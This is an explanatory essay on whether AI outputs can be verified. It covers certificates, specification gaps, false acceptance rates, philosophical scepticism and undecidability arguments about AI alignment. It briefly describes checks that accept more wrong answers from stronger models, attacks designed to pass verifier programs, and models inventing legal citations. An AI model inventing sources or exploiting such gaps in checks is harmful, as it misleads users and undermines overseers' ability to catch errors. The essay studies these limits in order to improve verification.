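# Global and local scepticism about verifying AI outputs

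## What checking an AI output involves, and two kinds of doubt about it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write software and draft documents, and some of what they produce is wrong. Verifying an output means establishing, by some procedure and to a stated standard, that it is correct or fit for its purpose. The broadest doubt about verification is that nobody can verify any AI output, whatever the task. Narrower doubts concern a particular kind of output or procedure, such as whether looking up citations catches the incorrect ones.

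Suppose one model produces the equation 8051 = 83 × 97, a citation to a court case to support a legal argument, and a plan for a two-year research project.

Anyone who can multiply can check in a minute, without any trick, that 83 × 97 = 8051, but finding the factors is harder. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest from around 1960, before pocket calculators existed, that allowed five minutes to factor 8051. Pomerance, who later invented one of the main factoring methods, spent too long looking for a trick and missed the problem. The trick is that 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

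Arithmetic can't verify the citation. Someone has to look up the case, read it to see whether the court held what the model attributes to it, and check whether a later court overruled it. An invented case fails at the first step, but a real case that went the other way fails only at the second, so "I looked it up" could mean that someone completed all three checks or only confirmed that the case exists.

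Nobody can look up whether the research plan is right, but a specialist can search it for flaws, such as a missing control group or a question that somebody answered years ago. The project's results will come two years too late to help the funder decide, and even a good plan can lead to nothing. The word "correct" also fits badly, because the funder wants to know whether the plan is worth the money, and competent people may disagree about that.

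So the question "can this be verified?" gets a different answer for each output, though one model produced them all.

### Checks, certificates and the specification gap

A check is a procedure, such as multiplying two numbers or looking up a case, that accepts or rejects an output. Some outputs come with extra material that makes them easier to check. Computer scientists call this material a certificate.

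McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, illustrate the idea with a network of points and links. The task is to decide whether every point can be coloured red or blue so that no link joins two points of the same colour. If the program answers only "yes" or "no", the user has to trust it. If the answer is "yes", the certificate is the colouring, and the user checks it link by link. If the answer is "no", the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of links. Colours must alternate around a loop, but when the number of links is odd, the last point gets the same colour as the first, to which it is linked. The user confirms that the loop exists in the network and counts its links. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the loop, or even that every uncolourable network contains one.

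What a passed check establishes depends on what it tested. NIST's *verification*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives the engineers' definition of the term, which is confirmation by objective evidence that something meets its specified requirements. A second entry, *attribute validation*, defines validation as confirmation that something meets the requirements "for a specific intended use". An output can therefore meet its specified requirements but not those for its intended use. The specification gap is the difference between what a check tests and what the user wanted.

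*claimcheck* (2026) gives an example from software. A programmer wants a program that sorts a list and writes the requirement as "the output must be in increasing order", but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because nothing in an empty list is out of order, and a machine can prove that it does. The researchers also labelled the specifications of some of their examples in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, as defective. All of those examples still passed the prover.

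A stricter kind of check does not help with this. *Intent Formalization* (2026) explains that tests compare a program with its specification on finitely many inputs, runtime checks do so each time the program runs, and proofs cover all inputs. All of them take the specification as given. Even the factorisation example has a small gap of this sort, because 8051 = 1 × 8051 also passes the multiplication check. A user who wanted prime factors must also check that neither 83 nor 97 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

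### Verifying an output and verifying a system

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score is an average over many questions and does not guarantee that this answer is correct. He has evidence about the system but none about this particular output.

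Conversely, Bob could establish that the answer is right while knowing nothing about the model. McConnell and colleagues recommend certificates because it is difficult to show that a complicated program is free of bugs, but often easy to show that one of its outputs is correct. Pomerance similarly observes that people can factor numbers without a theorem that their method works in general, because anyone can test the factor it yields.

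A reader can verify that 8051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying the factors, without understanding how the model found them. This is a counterexample to the common argument that nobody can verify what a model produces because nobody understands how it works. The argument has more force for the research plan, which comes with no certificate, so a reader may have to rely in large part on the track record of the system that wrote it.

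Amit and colleagues make the stronger kind of assurance precise. Their verifier is a fixed algorithm that questions the model about its answer and then accepts or rejects it. The verifier has "soundness error" s if, for every question and every wrong answer, it accepts with probability at most s, whatever strategy the model follows. Because this bound is a property of the verifier, a worse model would produce more rejections, but any given wrong answer would still be accepted with probability at most s.

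### Who can check, and at what cost

The claim that nobody can check an AI output is easy to confuse with the claim that a particular person cannot check it with the time or resources they have. For example, a person without access to law reports cannot verify a legal citation that a law librarian can. Better tools, more money or a good certificate can remove this second kind of obstacle, but not the first.

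*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a reviewer with limited time, attention and expertise. One of its examples is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule is free of conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 50 requirements about speakers and rooms, and it violates one. An organiser who checks one requirement at random finds the violation 2% of the time. Checking 25 different requirements at random finds it half the time, and checking all 50 always finds it, if the organiser makes no mistakes.

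But people make mistakes. If the organiser misreads one entry in a hundred as a conflict, and rejects the schedule at the first apparent conflict, then 50 checks will reject a conflict-free schedule about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Zhang and colleagues therefore set two targets, one for the probability of accepting a false claim and one for the probability of rejecting a true one. A review long enough to meet the first may be too long to meet the second. Breaking the work up can help. In their example of multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), five small randomised checks meet both targets, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not. This result depends on assumed figures for how demanding each step is.

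The choice of check can also depend on the resources each one requires. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) assumes that a fully reliable check exists but takes a lot of resources to run. Its algorithm chooses among less demanding checks, which differ in resource use and error rate, and learns which one to use from the reliable check's results. The aim is to keep both false acceptances and false rejections below fixed limits. A user in this position who cannot verify an answer has run out of resources, but the answer is still verifiable.

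### How often a check fails

A check's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Its sensitivity to error is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, so the two add up to 100%. Biometrics uses a similar term, NIST's *false accept rate (FAR)*, for the proportion of false identity claims that a system confirms.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that a check accepts 98% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts 882 right outputs and 20 wrong ones, so 2.2% of the outputs it accepts are wrong. If the wrong outputs were instead of a kind that the check accepts 80% of the time, it would accept 80 of them, and 8.3% of the outputs it accepts would be wrong.

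| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Total accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| False acceptance rate 20% | 882 | 20 | 902 | 2.2% |
| False acceptance rate 80% | 882 | 80 | 962 | 8.3% |

A user cares about the last column, which depends on how many outputs were wrong to begin with as well as on the false acceptance rate. Similarly, the meaning of a positive medical test depends on how common the disease is, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the check with the 20% false acceptance rate would accept 490 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, so 17% of the accepted outputs would be wrong.

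That primer advises readers to treat a test's sensitivity as a stable property of the test. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, are more cautious. They say that a test developed in a high-risk group will typically miss a larger share of cases in a low-risk one. The cautious view looks right for checks on AI outputs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions. On mathematics, the model Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B.

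The researchers' explanation is that weak models contradict themselves in ways that are easy to spot, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. The models are now old, and their percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. But the pattern is a problem for anyone who tests a check once and then keeps using it as models improve.

A stronger model can still leave the user better off. If it gets only 20 outputs in 1,000 wrong, and 80% of those pass the check, then 16 of about 976 accepted outputs are wrong. That is 1.6%, lower than the 2.2% above. But the check makes very little difference, since the share would have been 2% without it.

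An average can also hide which errors get through. A false acceptance rate of 20% may mean that every wrong output has a one in five chance of passing. It may also mean that the check always catches 80 out of 100 wrong outputs and always misses the other 20, so the rate will rise sharply if a model makes mostly the errors that the check misses. The guarantees that Amit and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues work with rule out this second case, because they cap the probability of passing for each wrong output separately. Such a cap can come from, for example, a random choice among known requirements. It is hard to see what would provide one for a research plan.

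A check can also fail by rejecting right outputs. *VerifierBench* (2026) measured how well 19 models write programs that check the work of AI agents. Every model's checks were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks rejected every attack designed to get past them but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions. At those rates, a user would reject all the wrong outputs but keep only 207 of the 900 right ones.

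### Global and local scepticism

Philosophers sort sceptical views by how much they cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* entry defines scepticism about a field of propositions as the claim that suspending judgment is the only justified attitude towards them. Echeverri (2025), in *Skepticism*, distinguishes universal scepticism, which covers every proposition, from scepticism about whole classes of propositions, such as moral claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Skepticism* uses "local" for doubts about one subject matter.

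Applied to AI, global scepticism is the claim that no AI output can be verified, whatever the task. Local scepticism is the claim that outputs of one kind cannot be verified, or cannot be verified by a given check. In philosophy, even the global claim about AI would count as fairly local, because it doesn't cover beliefs from other sources. For example, someone who thinks it is worthless to ask a model to confirm its own citations is a local sceptic about that check, and can consistently trust a search of the law reports.

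The 1,000 outputs give a way to test whether a doubt is informative, that is, whether it helps anyone to decide which outputs to accept. Before any check, the odds that an output is wrong are 100 to 900. Among the outputs that a check accepts, those odds become:

(100 ÷ 900) × (share of wrong outputs accepted ÷ share of right outputs accepted)

With rates of 20% and 98%, the result is 20 to 882, as in the table. A procedure that gives every output the same verdict treats right and wrong outputs alike, so the odds don't change. Labelling all 1,000 outputs "unverified", or all of them "fine", leaves the share of errors at 10%. Tossing a coin for each output also leaves it at 10% on average, because it would accept about 450 right outputs and 50 wrong ones.

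A claim that fails this test gives no reason to favour one output over another, but it can still be true. It may even support a decision about the whole batch. A user who refuses all 1,000 outputs avoids 100 errors and gives up 900 right answers, which could be sensible if a single error were catastrophic.

A measured false acceptance rate can give a user a reason to change how they check outputs. Suppose a user has been assuming a rate of 20% and learns that, for outputs of this kind, it is 80%. The expected share of errors among the accepted outputs rises from 2.2% to 8.3%, which is a reason to add a second check. Suppose the accepted outputs include 80 errors. If the second check accepts 98% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it cuts the 80 errors to 16 and their share to 1.8%. If it tends to miss the same errors as the first, most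 of the 80 will pass again.

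## The general sceptical argument, and the objections from high standards and generality

A user who suspects that a check misses some errors can add a second check, but the second may miss errors too, and so may a third. A global sceptic about AI holds that this problem remains for every output, however many checks the user runs. Philosophers have made arguments of this form about human knowledge since ancient Greece. Juan Comesaña and Peter Klein set out the main ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on scepticism, which they revised in January 2026.

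A sceptic about AI outputs doubts every proposition of the form "this AI output is correct". Because the doubt is limited to these propositions, the sceptic can still trust the sceptical argument, as long as a person wrote it. A global sceptic, who doubts every proposition, has to decide whether to doubt scepticism as well.

Suppose a tenant asks a model for help getting a deposit back. The model drafts a letter that cites a case as one in which the court ordered a landlord to return a deposit. The tenant finds the case in a law database, reads the judgment and confirms that it matches the letter's description, and confirms that no later court overruled it. A sceptic can still give three arguments that the tenant is not justified in believing the citation is correct.

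### The regress argument

The sceptic asks why the tenant trusts the citation, and the tenant points to the database. Asked why the database is trustworthy, the tenant answers that its publisher compares the text with the court's own records. The sceptic then asks about the publisher. Sooner or later the tenant runs out of answers or repeats an earlier one, and nobody can go on giving new answers forever. Philosophers call this problem Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient sceptic. As an argument about the citation, it runs:

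1. If the tenant's belief that the citation is correct is justified, it is justified either by other beliefs or without their help.
2. No belief is justified without the help of other beliefs.
3. So the tenant's belief must belong to a chain in which each belief rests on another.
4. Any such chain goes on forever, circles back on itself, or ends in a belief that nothing justifies.
5. No chain of these kinds justifies anything.
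6. So the tenant's belief is not justified.

The same chain forms when one AI system supervises another, since somebody then has to check the supervisor.

The usual replies differ over where checking can stop. Foundationalists reject step 2 because they think experience can justify a belief directly, so the tenant's reading of the judgment can end the chain. Some add that a source of belief only has to be reliable, and that nobody has to prove its reliability first. On this view, a reliable law database can justify the tenant's belief even if the tenant has never tested it.

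Coherentists think that beliefs support one another as a system rather than in a chain, much as the judgment, a textbook that discusses it and later cases that cite it fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the main objection with two people, one reading and one swimming, who swap all their beliefs. Each new set is as coherent as before, but the reader now believes that she is swimming. The objection matters for AI outputs because a model that invents a case can also invent a matching summary, case number and quotation. Their agreement is weak evidence that the case exists, much weaker than a match with a court's records.

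Two other replies are less common. Infinitists accept an endless chain of reasons, provided that a further reason is always available when someone asks for one. Positists, as the encyclopedia calls them, think that chains end in unjustified assumptions that everyone needs.

The regress arises in practice. To measure a check's false acceptance rate, someone needs outputs already known to be wrong, and has to identify them by some other method. But the sceptic needs the stronger claim that a check gives no support until someone has verified it. Foundationalists who care only about reliability deny this, and the regress argument by itself gives them no reason to change their minds.

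### The closure argument

The second argument does not need a chain of questions. It uses one hypothesis, that the citation contains an error that all the tenant's checks missed:

1. If the tenant is justified in believing that the citation is correct, then the tenant is justified in believing that it contains no missed error.
2. The tenant is not justified in believing that it contains no missed error.
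3. So the tenant is not justified in believing that the citation is correct.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. The first premise rests on the closure principle, which holds that if someone is justified in believing p, and p entails q, then they are justified in believing q. The entailment holds here because a correct citation has no errors, and therefore no missed errors.

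The principle needs some repairs because every proposition entails every logical truth, including some too complicated for anyone to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore limits closure to obvious entailments between propositions that the person can grasp and that could have been either true or false. This version applies to the citation but not to the equation 8051 = 83 × 97, which could not have been false. To cast doubt on the equation, a sceptic has to question something that could have gone wrong, such as the reader's multiplication.

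Fred Dretske rejected closure because of cases like this one. A visitor to a zoo sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and seems to know that they are zebras. But painted mules would look the same, so Dretske thought the visitor does not know that the animals are not painted mules. Defenders of closure reply that the visitor can have separate grounds for believing that they are not painted mules, because closure requires only that the visitor has some justification for each belief, not the same justification for both.

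Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge also conflicts with closure. Nozick held that someone knows p only if they would not believe p if it were false, a condition called sensitivity. The belief that no error was missed can never meet this condition, because a tenant whose checks had missed an error would still believe that they had missed nothing. But sensitivity looks too strict. Someone who leaves iced lemonade in the hot sun and goes indoors for half an hour knows that it is no longer ice-cold, even though they would still believe this if some freak event had kept it cold.

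Ernest Sosa proposed a different condition, safety, which requires that the person could not easily have formed the belief on the same basis and been wrong. Sensitivity roughly corresponds to the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts, while safety roughly corresponds to the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In the earlier example, the check accepts 20% of wrong outputs, but only 2.2% of the outputs it accepts are wrong. Safety has its own counterexamples, but it is closer to what a user wants.

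Denying closure may not be enough to stop the sceptic. *Epistemic closure skepticism and defeasibility* points out that a sceptic can use weaker principles instead, although it also argues that one of these is false.

### The underdetermination argument

Why think that the tenant has no justification for ruling out a missed error? The usual reason is that everything would look the same to the tenant if there were one. This can also serve as an argument of its own:

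1. The tenant's evidence would be the same if the citation contained an error that all the checks missed.
2. So the evidence does not favour "the citation is correct" over "the citation contains a missed error".
3. If the evidence does not favour the first of these over the second, the tenant is not justified in believing that the citation is correct.
4. So the tenant is not justified in believing it.

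Timothy Williamson rejects the claim that the evidence is the same. He holds that a person's evidence is whatever that person knows. If nothing has gone wrong, the tenant knows what the court held, and so has more evidence than a tenant whose checks missed an error. A sceptic will object that the dispute is about whether the tenant knows this.

A less contentious reply uses a calculation. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 900 are right and 20 have an error that the check will miss, so the ratio before anyone runs the check is 45 to 1. Among the accepted outputs, the ratio is 882 to 20, or about 44 to 1.

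The sceptic is therefore correct that passing a check is no evidence against an error that the check would miss. In this example, it is very slight evidence for such an error. But a right output is still more likely than an undetected error, because right outputs were far more common before the check, which helps by removing the other 80 wrong outputs. Step 3 of the argument leaves out the fact that a person can be justified in believing something partly because of what they knew before they ran the check.

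The 45 to 1 figure came from earlier outputs that somebody examined more thoroughly, so the sceptic can object that using it assumes new outputs resemble old ones. David Hume argued in 1739 that nobody can justify this kind of assumption, because logic alone cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, and an argument from past experience already assumes it. If Hume was right, his argument applies equally to the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. His general doubt is different from the more specific worry that this year's model makes different mistakes from last year's, which someone can investigate by testing both models.

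### The high-standards objection

Many people first respond to these arguments by saying that the sceptic expects too much. According to this high-standards objection, "nobody can verify an AI output" is true only if "verify" means ruling out every possible error.

David Lewis took the demand to rule out every possibility of error more seriously than most of the sceptic's opponents do. In *Elusive knowledge* (1996), he points out that the sentence "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error" sounds contradictory. Infallibilism is the view that it really is contradictory, because knowing something requires evidence that eliminates every possibility in which it is false. Since nobody can eliminate the possibility that a drug in the tap water is causing hallucinations, infallibilism seems to imply that people know almost nothing. Peter Unger accepted that conclusion in *Ignorance*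 (1975).

Unger compared knowledge with flatness. A flat surface has no bumps, and a close enough look reveals bumps on every real table, so strictly speaking no table is flat. Lewis drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison, because people who call a table flat are rightly ignoring the tiny bumps. Similarly, someone in a pub who says that every glass is empty is not talking about all the glasses in the world. On Lewis's definition, a person knows something if their evidence eliminates every possibility of error except those that "we are properly ignoring".

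Much of the paper is about which possibilities people may properly ignore. Nobody may properly ignore what is actually the case, so a tenant whose citation is wrong does not know that it is right, however careful the checks were. Nor may people ignore a possibility that they have good reason to take seriously, and when a mistake would be disastrous, even a small reason is enough. Models do invent cases, so the tenant has to eliminate that possibility, which they can do by looking up the case. But people may normally assume that their eyesight and memory are working and that what others tell them is true. In Lewis's example, a jury may ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer.

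Finally, people are not ignoring a possibility if they are thinking about it. Once the sceptic mentions an error that every check misses, the sentence "the tenant knows that the citation is correct" becomes false in that conversation. When the conversation moves on, people can say it truly again. Lewis's view is a form of contextualism, the theory that what it takes for "she knows" to be true depends on the context in which someone says it. Stewart Cohen applied the same idea to "justified", which on his view works like "tall". A ten-year-old can be tall for her age but not for a basketball player, and a belief can be justified by everyday standards but not by those of a philosophy seminar.

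Lewis's view gives some support to people who doubt AI outputs. He thinks that nobody knows in advance that their lottery ticket will lose, however many tickets there are, because each ticket is relevantly like the one that will win. By the same reasoning, a user who knows only that 20 of 902 accepted outputs are wrong, and not which 20, does not know that any particular output is right. This seems correct, but its importance is limited. Lewis remarks that a juror's main concern is how strongly to believe that the accused is guilty and whether to convict, rather than whether the word "know" applies. Likewise, the main concern of a user with a letter to send is how strongly to believe that it is right and whether to send it.

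### The sceptic's reply about standards

Sceptics have a good reply to the high-standards objection. Echeverri observes that philosophers treat scepticism as the conclusion of a paradoxical argument, although people commonly picture the sceptic as a stubborn person with higher standards than everyone else. The closure argument does not require certainty. Justification comes in degrees, and closure holds at every degree, so if the tenant has some justification for "the citation is correct", the tenant must have at least as much for "it contains no missed error". If the tenant has no justification for believing that there is no missed error, the tenant has none for believing that the citation is correct, however low the standard.

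The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that contextualism cannot answer this reply by itself. A contextualist says that the tenant meets the everyday standard for ruling out a missed error, but the sceptic denies that the tenant has any justification for ruling one out. The contextualist needs a further argument that the tenant has some justification.

Whether there is such an argument depends on what "missed error" means. Suppose first that it means an error that the tenant's three checks missed. Other people can then collect evidence about such errors. A law librarian could take 200 citations that passed the same three checks and examine each one more thoroughly. If the librarian finds mistakes in four, a tenant with a similar citation has good reason to be about 98% confident that it contains no missed error. That gives the tenant some justification, and more than enough for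 a letter to a landlord, so on this reading the sceptic's second premise is false by ordinary standards.

Now suppose that a "missed error" is one that the librarian would also miss and no other check would ever reveal. An audit cannot provide evidence that no such error exists, because it could not detect one. This makes the sceptic's premise much harder to deny, and philosophers who deny it mostly rely on something other than observation. Crispin Wright, for example, argues that people are entitled to assume they are not victims of undetectable deception, because without that assumption they could not justify any belief.

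On this second reading the sceptic's reply succeeds, because the argument needs no high standard and contextualism alone does not answer it. But if the tenant has no justification at all for believing the citation correct, even after looking up the case and reading the judgment, then, strangely, the tenant is in no better position than another who copied the citation without reading the case. A sceptic who thinks the first tenant is even slightly better off has admitted that checks provide some justification, and how much they provide depends on their error rates.

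### The generality objection

A librarian's citation or a thermometer reading could also contain an undetectable error. The first part of the generality objection is that the sceptic's argument, if it works, also works against human experts and instruments. That does not refute the sceptic, who may accept the wider conclusion. But someone who trusts librarians and thermometers cannot use the argument to justify distrusting only AI.

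The other part of the objection is that the argument gives no reason to trust one output more than another. It applies equally to a factorisation that anyone can multiply out, a citation that the tenant has looked up, and a two-year research plan. It therefore fails the earlier test of whether a doubt is informative.

Even an infallibilist can accept that some checks give better knowledge than others. Lewis describes looking around his study for Possum the cat. If he doesn't see Possum, he can truly say that the cat is not there, while ignoring the possibility that Possum is shut in a desk drawer. If he also opens the drawers, he knows it better, because he has eliminated more possibilities and ignores fewer. Similarly, a tenant who reads the judgment knows better that the citation is right than one who only confirms that the case exists.

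J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, gave the classic argument that a doubt has to be specific. In his essay "Other Minds" (1946), someone claims to see a goldfinch and, when asked how they know, mentions its red head. An objector may fairly reply that woodpeckers have red heads too, because this identifies what is missing and how to supply it. But an objector who only repeats "That's not enough" has to specify what Austin called a "definite lack", and if they cannot, the objection is silly. Austin wrote that enough "doesn't mean everything", so the speaker does not normally have to show that the bird isn't stuffed.

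The tenant can apply this test. "A later court may have overruled the case" identifies a definite lack, which the tenant can address by searching for later cases. "It may be wrong in a way that no check can reveal" gives the tenant nothing to look for.

Leite (2009), in *Austin, Dreams, and Skepticism*, explains what makes a challenge fair. The mere fact that people make mistakes is not a reason to think that someone has made one now. It would be a reason if the person wasn't wearing their glasses, or if they often got similar things wrong in similar circumstances. By this test, "AI models make mistakes" is a weak reason to doubt the citation, while "this model often invents cases about deposits" is a strong one.

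A concrete reason for doubt can also limit which evidence a person may use. Leite gives the example of someone who learns that an acquaintance is a habitual liar and wants to mislead them. They cannot dismiss this worry by relying on things they believe only because the acquaintance said so, and need evidence from elsewhere. Likewise, a tenant who learns that a model often invents cases cannot establish that a case it cited is real by asking the same model. This doubt applies to a great many outputs at once, but the tenant can still act on it by checking sources outside the model.

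In *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), Austin drew the wider conclusion that there could be no "general answer" to questions about what is evidence for what, or what "can or can't be verified" (quoted in Longworth 2016, *Enough is Enough*). He thought the answers depend on the circumstances. Tracks on the ground and buckets of pig food are evidence that a pig is nearby, but seeing the pig settles the question. Similarly, a textbook's summary is evidence of what a court held, but reading the judgment normally settles it. "Nobody can verify any AI output" is a general answer of the kind Austin thought impossible.

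### What does the goldfinch show?

Philosophers disagree about how much Austin's example establishes, partly because it raises the question of closure again. Oxford University Press' *J. L. Austin, "Other Minds," and the goldfinch* sets out the puzzle. The speaker knows that the bird is a goldfinch and that a goldfinch isn't a stuffed bird, so it seems that the speaker can work out that this bird isn't stuffed. But Austin allows that the speaker can't show this, and he also seems to think that people who know something can show it, so these claims cannot all be true.

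According to Longworth, Mark Kaplan thinks Austin would allow that the speaker can know that the bird is a goldfinch without being in a position to know that it isn't stuffed. Leite thinks the speaker can know both. Background knowledge, such as that nobody has a motive to put stuffed birds in the garden, can make it reasonable to dismiss the possibility that the bird is stuffed, even if it does not prove that the bird is real. In *Making the Best of Austin's Goldfinch* (2020), Gustafsson also disagrees with Kaplan, and emphasises the role of law-like generalisations in how people attribute knowledge. In *Kaplan's Way with Skepticism* (2022), Michael Williams takes Austin to be more radical than Kaplan does, and to question the very idea of a theory of knowledge.

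On Longworth's own reading, answering every specific challenge is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. He distinguishes knowing that there is no reason to suspect an error from merely being unaware of a reason. Knowing this justifies dismissing the possibility of error, but being unaware of a reason may only reflect how little someone has looked. For example, the absence of reports that a model invents cases is strong evidence if librarians have audited thousands of its citations, but almost no evidence if the model came out last week. So Austin's demand for a definite lack should not be used to excuse ignoring errors that nobody has yet tried to find.

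### Assessing everything at once

Williams had attacked the sceptic's generality more directly in *Unnatural Doubts* (1991). Sceptics ask whether people's knowledge of the world as a whole is justified, and Williams replied that such knowledge is not the kind of thing anyone can assess all at once. What counts as evidence for a belief depends on the inquiry and on what the inquirer takes for granted, so there is no single relation between evidence and the world that the sceptic could show to be inadequate.

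Leite reaches a similar conclusion from Austin's ideas. People need facts about the world to work out what counts as evidence for what. If they must set aside all such facts before they begin, they are certain to fail, but this would not show whether their beliefs are justified. The tenant would fail in the same way if asked to verify the citation without court records, books or witnesses.

Robert Fogelin thought that this kind of reply makes scepticism look more artificial than it is. In *Pyrrhonian Reflections on Knowledge and Justification* (1994), he argued that sceptical doubt grows out of the everyday practice of raising the level of scrutiny. A tenant who is content with the database may want a certified copy of the judgment if the dispute goes to court, and may then wonder about the clerk who certified it. Each step is ordinary, and no rule determines where to stop. Anthony Rudd's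 *Natural Doubts* (2008) likewise argues that sceptical doubts are natural and do not depend on a special philosophical theory.

They have a point. Austin's defenders can answer that there was a reason for the tenant's first step, since more was now at stake, but none for doubting the clerk. But people can raise the level of scrutiny just by thinking about what might go wrong, and careful people sometimes discover a real problem that way. Even Lewis agrees that there is a permanent lesson in scepticism, because almost all knowledge depends partly on ignoring possibilities nobody has eliminated.

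A claim can also be both fully general and important. "Every measurement has some error" doesn't rank one measurement above another, but it is a good reason to report margins of error and to avoid designs that fail if a single reading is slightly off. It is likewise true that any AI output could contain an error that nobody has noticed. This doesn't help the tenant decide whether to send the letter, but it is a reason to keep records and to prefer reversible decisions.

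### Putting a human expert in place of the AI

The sceptic's regress, closure and underdetermination arguments have no premise about how models work or how companies train them, so they apply equally when a human lawyer gives the tenant the same citation. The regress argument still applies because the tenant's belief still rests on the database and the publisher. The closure argument applies because the lawyer's citation could also contain an error that the tenant's checks missed. The underdetermination argument applies because the tenant's evidence would look the same if it did.

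The replies to the arguments apply differently to a lawyer and a model. Lewis thinks people are usually entitled to ignore a possibility if everyone around them ignores it and they all know this. Clients normally ignore the possibility that their lawyer made up a case. Users of a model have no such settled custom, though one could develop.

The error rates may differ too. A check designed to catch human mistakes could miss a larger share of a model's mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues found that the same check can accept far more wrong answers from one model than from another. Ten copies of one model are also more likely to make the same mistake than ten lawyers who trained in different places, so a second opinion from another copy may add very little. It can be hard to decide which past outputs are a guide to the present one, although this reference-class problem arises for human experts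 as well.

These are good reasons to treat a model's citation differently from a lawyer's. But each depends on facts that people can investigate, and those facts may differ between citations, software and medical scans. None of these reasons supports the conclusion that nobody can verify any AI output.

A sceptic who wants that conclusion about AI alone faces a dilemma. If they still trust other sources, such as court records, the tenant can check the model's citation against them. If they reject those sources too, the argument applies equally to the lawyer. The sceptic might answer that AI-written text could have entered the law database itself. That is a definite lack in Austin's sense, which the tenant can address by asking the court for a copy of the judgment.

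The sceptic has a better case with the research plan, because there is no record to compare it with, but the same is true of a plan written by a professor.

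## The argument from undecidability

The regress, closure and underdetermination arguments apply to a human lawyer as much as to a model. A sceptic who wants a conclusion about AI alone may find a stronger argument in computer science. An AI model is a computer program, and in 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can answer certain questions about all programs. If "is this system safe?" is one of those questions, it can seem to follow that nobody can verify an AI system or anything it produces.

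### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts to ten and then stops is said to halt. A program that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no rule for stopping, never halts. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt. Running the program doesn't always settle this, because a program that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow.

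Turing proved that no single program solves the halting problem in every case. Suppose that somebody has written one, called Checker. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, with these instructions:

1. Run Checker on Contrary's own code.
2. If Checker's answer is "halts", loop forever.
3. If Checker's answer is "runs forever", stop.

Whatever Checker answers about Contrary is wrong, so Checker cannot exist. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare Checker to a library catalogue that states, for every book, whether its author will write a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author reads the entry and does the opposite. Computer scientists call the halting problem undecidable because no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

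In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose a program called SortChecker could always determine whether a program sorts every list correctly. To find out whether a program P halts on an input w, we could write a new program that runs P on w, ignores the result, and then sorts its list by a method known to work. The new program sorts every list correctly if P halts on w, and otherwise never reaches the sorting step. Running SortChecker on the new program would therefore determine whether P halts on w. Since this works for every P and w, SortChecker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so SortChecker cannot exist.

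The same construction works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not for properties of the code itself, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting. Never producing a harmful output is a property of behaviour, and Melo and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary AI system, whether its outputs will always meet a given standard.

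### From the theorems to AI

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that there is a general limit on checking proofs, software and AI, which he calls unverifiability. He lists Rice's theorem among the obstacles, but his main argument is a version of the regress argument. Each checker must itself be checked, and the chain usually ends with a human whose reasoning nobody can verify. More checking raises the probability that a proof or program is correct, but he writes that "100% accurate verification is not possible, even in theory". He thinks the problem also applies to AI because an AI system can itself act as a verifier.

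The high-standards objection applies to this argument, and Yampolskiy largely accepts it. He expects probabilistic methods to provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", and he remarks that his own argument is probably correct but not guaranteed to be, a level of assurance that most users would accept for an AI output.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, also accepts that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program by examining its source code. He is concerned there with the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. But the regress applies to the tic-tac-toe program too, since the person who reads the code can make mistakes. If people can verify that program, then verification does not require 100% certainty, and the regress alone doesn't show that a more complicated system is unverifiable.

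Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, relies on theorems instead. The paper considers three properties that a verifier of AI systems might have:

- It is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system.
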